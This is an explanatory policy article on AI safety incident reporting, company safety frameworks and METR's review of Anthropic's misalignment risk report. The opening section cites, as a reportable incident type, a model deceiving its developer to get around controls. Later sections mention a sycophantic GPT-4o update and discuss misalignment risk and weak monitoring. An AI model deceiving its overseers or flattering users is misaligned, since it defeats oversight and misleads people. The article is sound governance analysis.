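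California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Most kinds of incident count in California only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach, though serious, would probably not have counted without evidence of such deception.

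California's law also requires developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. Officials can therefore see worrying evidence before anyone has been harmed, but the law gives them no power to stop the model.

The EU Code requires more active monitoring from companies that sign it. They must collect information after release, for instance from users' reports, and give suitable independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Better ways to draw out a capability often come from outside researchers, so this access should produce late evidence sooner.

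The six-monthly reports may be less useful than they seem. A company can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, and the duty covers only its most capable models. A company that replaces its best model every five months might never have to file a scheduled update, though many customers may keep using the older models. It would still have to respond to specific evidence about those older models.

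OpenAI has set deadlines for publicly disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, may take longer and have no fixed deadline, and the most serious cases are likely to be complex. The deadlines are still a big improvement on earlier practice, since one of the six newly disclosed incidents was about 11 months old. Any employee can flag an incident, and employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

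California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. If a company promises that it "will" update its report after a major incident and doesn't, the state has a case against it. Saying only that it "may" update its assessment commits a company to very little. The requirement therefore also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

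The EU's maximum penalties are much larger than California's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision about a profitable model, though the publicity from the fine might affect it.

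### How the company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They include whether a company looks for new risks after deployment and updates its assessments with what it finds.

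The scores were low, ranging from 8 to 35 percent in the version published in December 2025. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any company set numerical limits on the risk it would accept, specified the capabilities that would make it pause development, or had a systematic way to identify unknown risks.

Companies could close the gap between 35 and 52 percent by copying one another, which is encouraging. Going above 52 percent would require practices that no AI developer had adopted, and some of these may not suit AI yet. An aircraft maker can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so a numerical limit could seem more precise than it is. The lack of data is no excuse for failing to update an assessment with new evidence,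 because updating requires no such estimate.

The scores are also a limited guide to the present, because Google, Anthropic and Meta have all revised their frameworks since then. The study also measured what companies had written, which can differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, although its framework did not cover the problem. A company with an excellent framework can also fail to recognise the first warning.

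### "Low risk" because the model is limited

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why even a favourable assessment can go out of date quickly. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

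For a model to cause a catastrophe in this way, it has to be able to do so, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail. Suppose that the chance of the first is 1 percent. If the model is able, there is a 10 percent chance that it will try, and if it tries, a 50 percent chance that the safeguards will fail. The overall risk is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. Now suppose that the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough, while its alignment and safeguards are exactly as good as before. The risk is

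0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025

or one in 40, which is 50 times as high. To bring it back to one in 2,000, the developer would have to make its alignment and safeguards 50 times as effective in combination.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. A developer that relies on good safeguards can carry some of its confidence over to the next model if it checks that the safeguards still work, but one that relies on the model's limitations loses that protection as soon as the limitations disappear. This can happen even without a new model, because better tools and larger computing budgets let people get more out of the old one.

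It may also happen unnoticed. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the date Anthropic's conclusion described. By then, readers who took the conclusion to cover Anthropic's latest models could have been wrong.

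The review still offers some reassurance about the models it covered. Limited capability is a good reason to release a model, and for years it was the main one. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to deploy. But a conclusion about July's models should not be treated as permission to release December's.

### The case for flexible rules

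Companies have good reasons to avoid rigid rules. Google points out that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that it can't always predict which safeguards a future model will need. Meta keeps no fixed set of tests for the same reason. METR likewise notes in its comparison of company policies that developers may change their policies as they learn more about the risks.

OpenAI's experience supports the argument against fixing test methods in law. Its original framework measured the effect of safeguards by repeating capability tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI later called this approach flawed and began to examine how well each safeguard worked. A model that refuses every question in a capability test will get a low score, but that score is little evidence of whether a determined attacker could get past the refusals. If a law had required the old method in 2023,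 companies would have had to keep using a bad test.

Frequent releases also make it impractical to assess every update fully. Some of the better tests take weeks, and many updates only fix small faults or make a model cheaper to run. If each update had to wait for every test, companies would probably delay safety improvements too. Meta adds that developers should weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks, which is reasonable if they remember that the people who bear the risks may not be the ones who benefit.

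But flexibility works only if companies use it to keep their rules up to date. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to make further changes before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. When OpenAI put Astra at the "Critical" level on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

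The arguments for flexibility mostly concern how to test a model and which safeguards to use. They are much weaker as reasons not to specify when a company must reconsider a release or who should decide. OpenAI can't know in advance what its next investigation will find, but it has still promised results within six or 12 business days in most cases.
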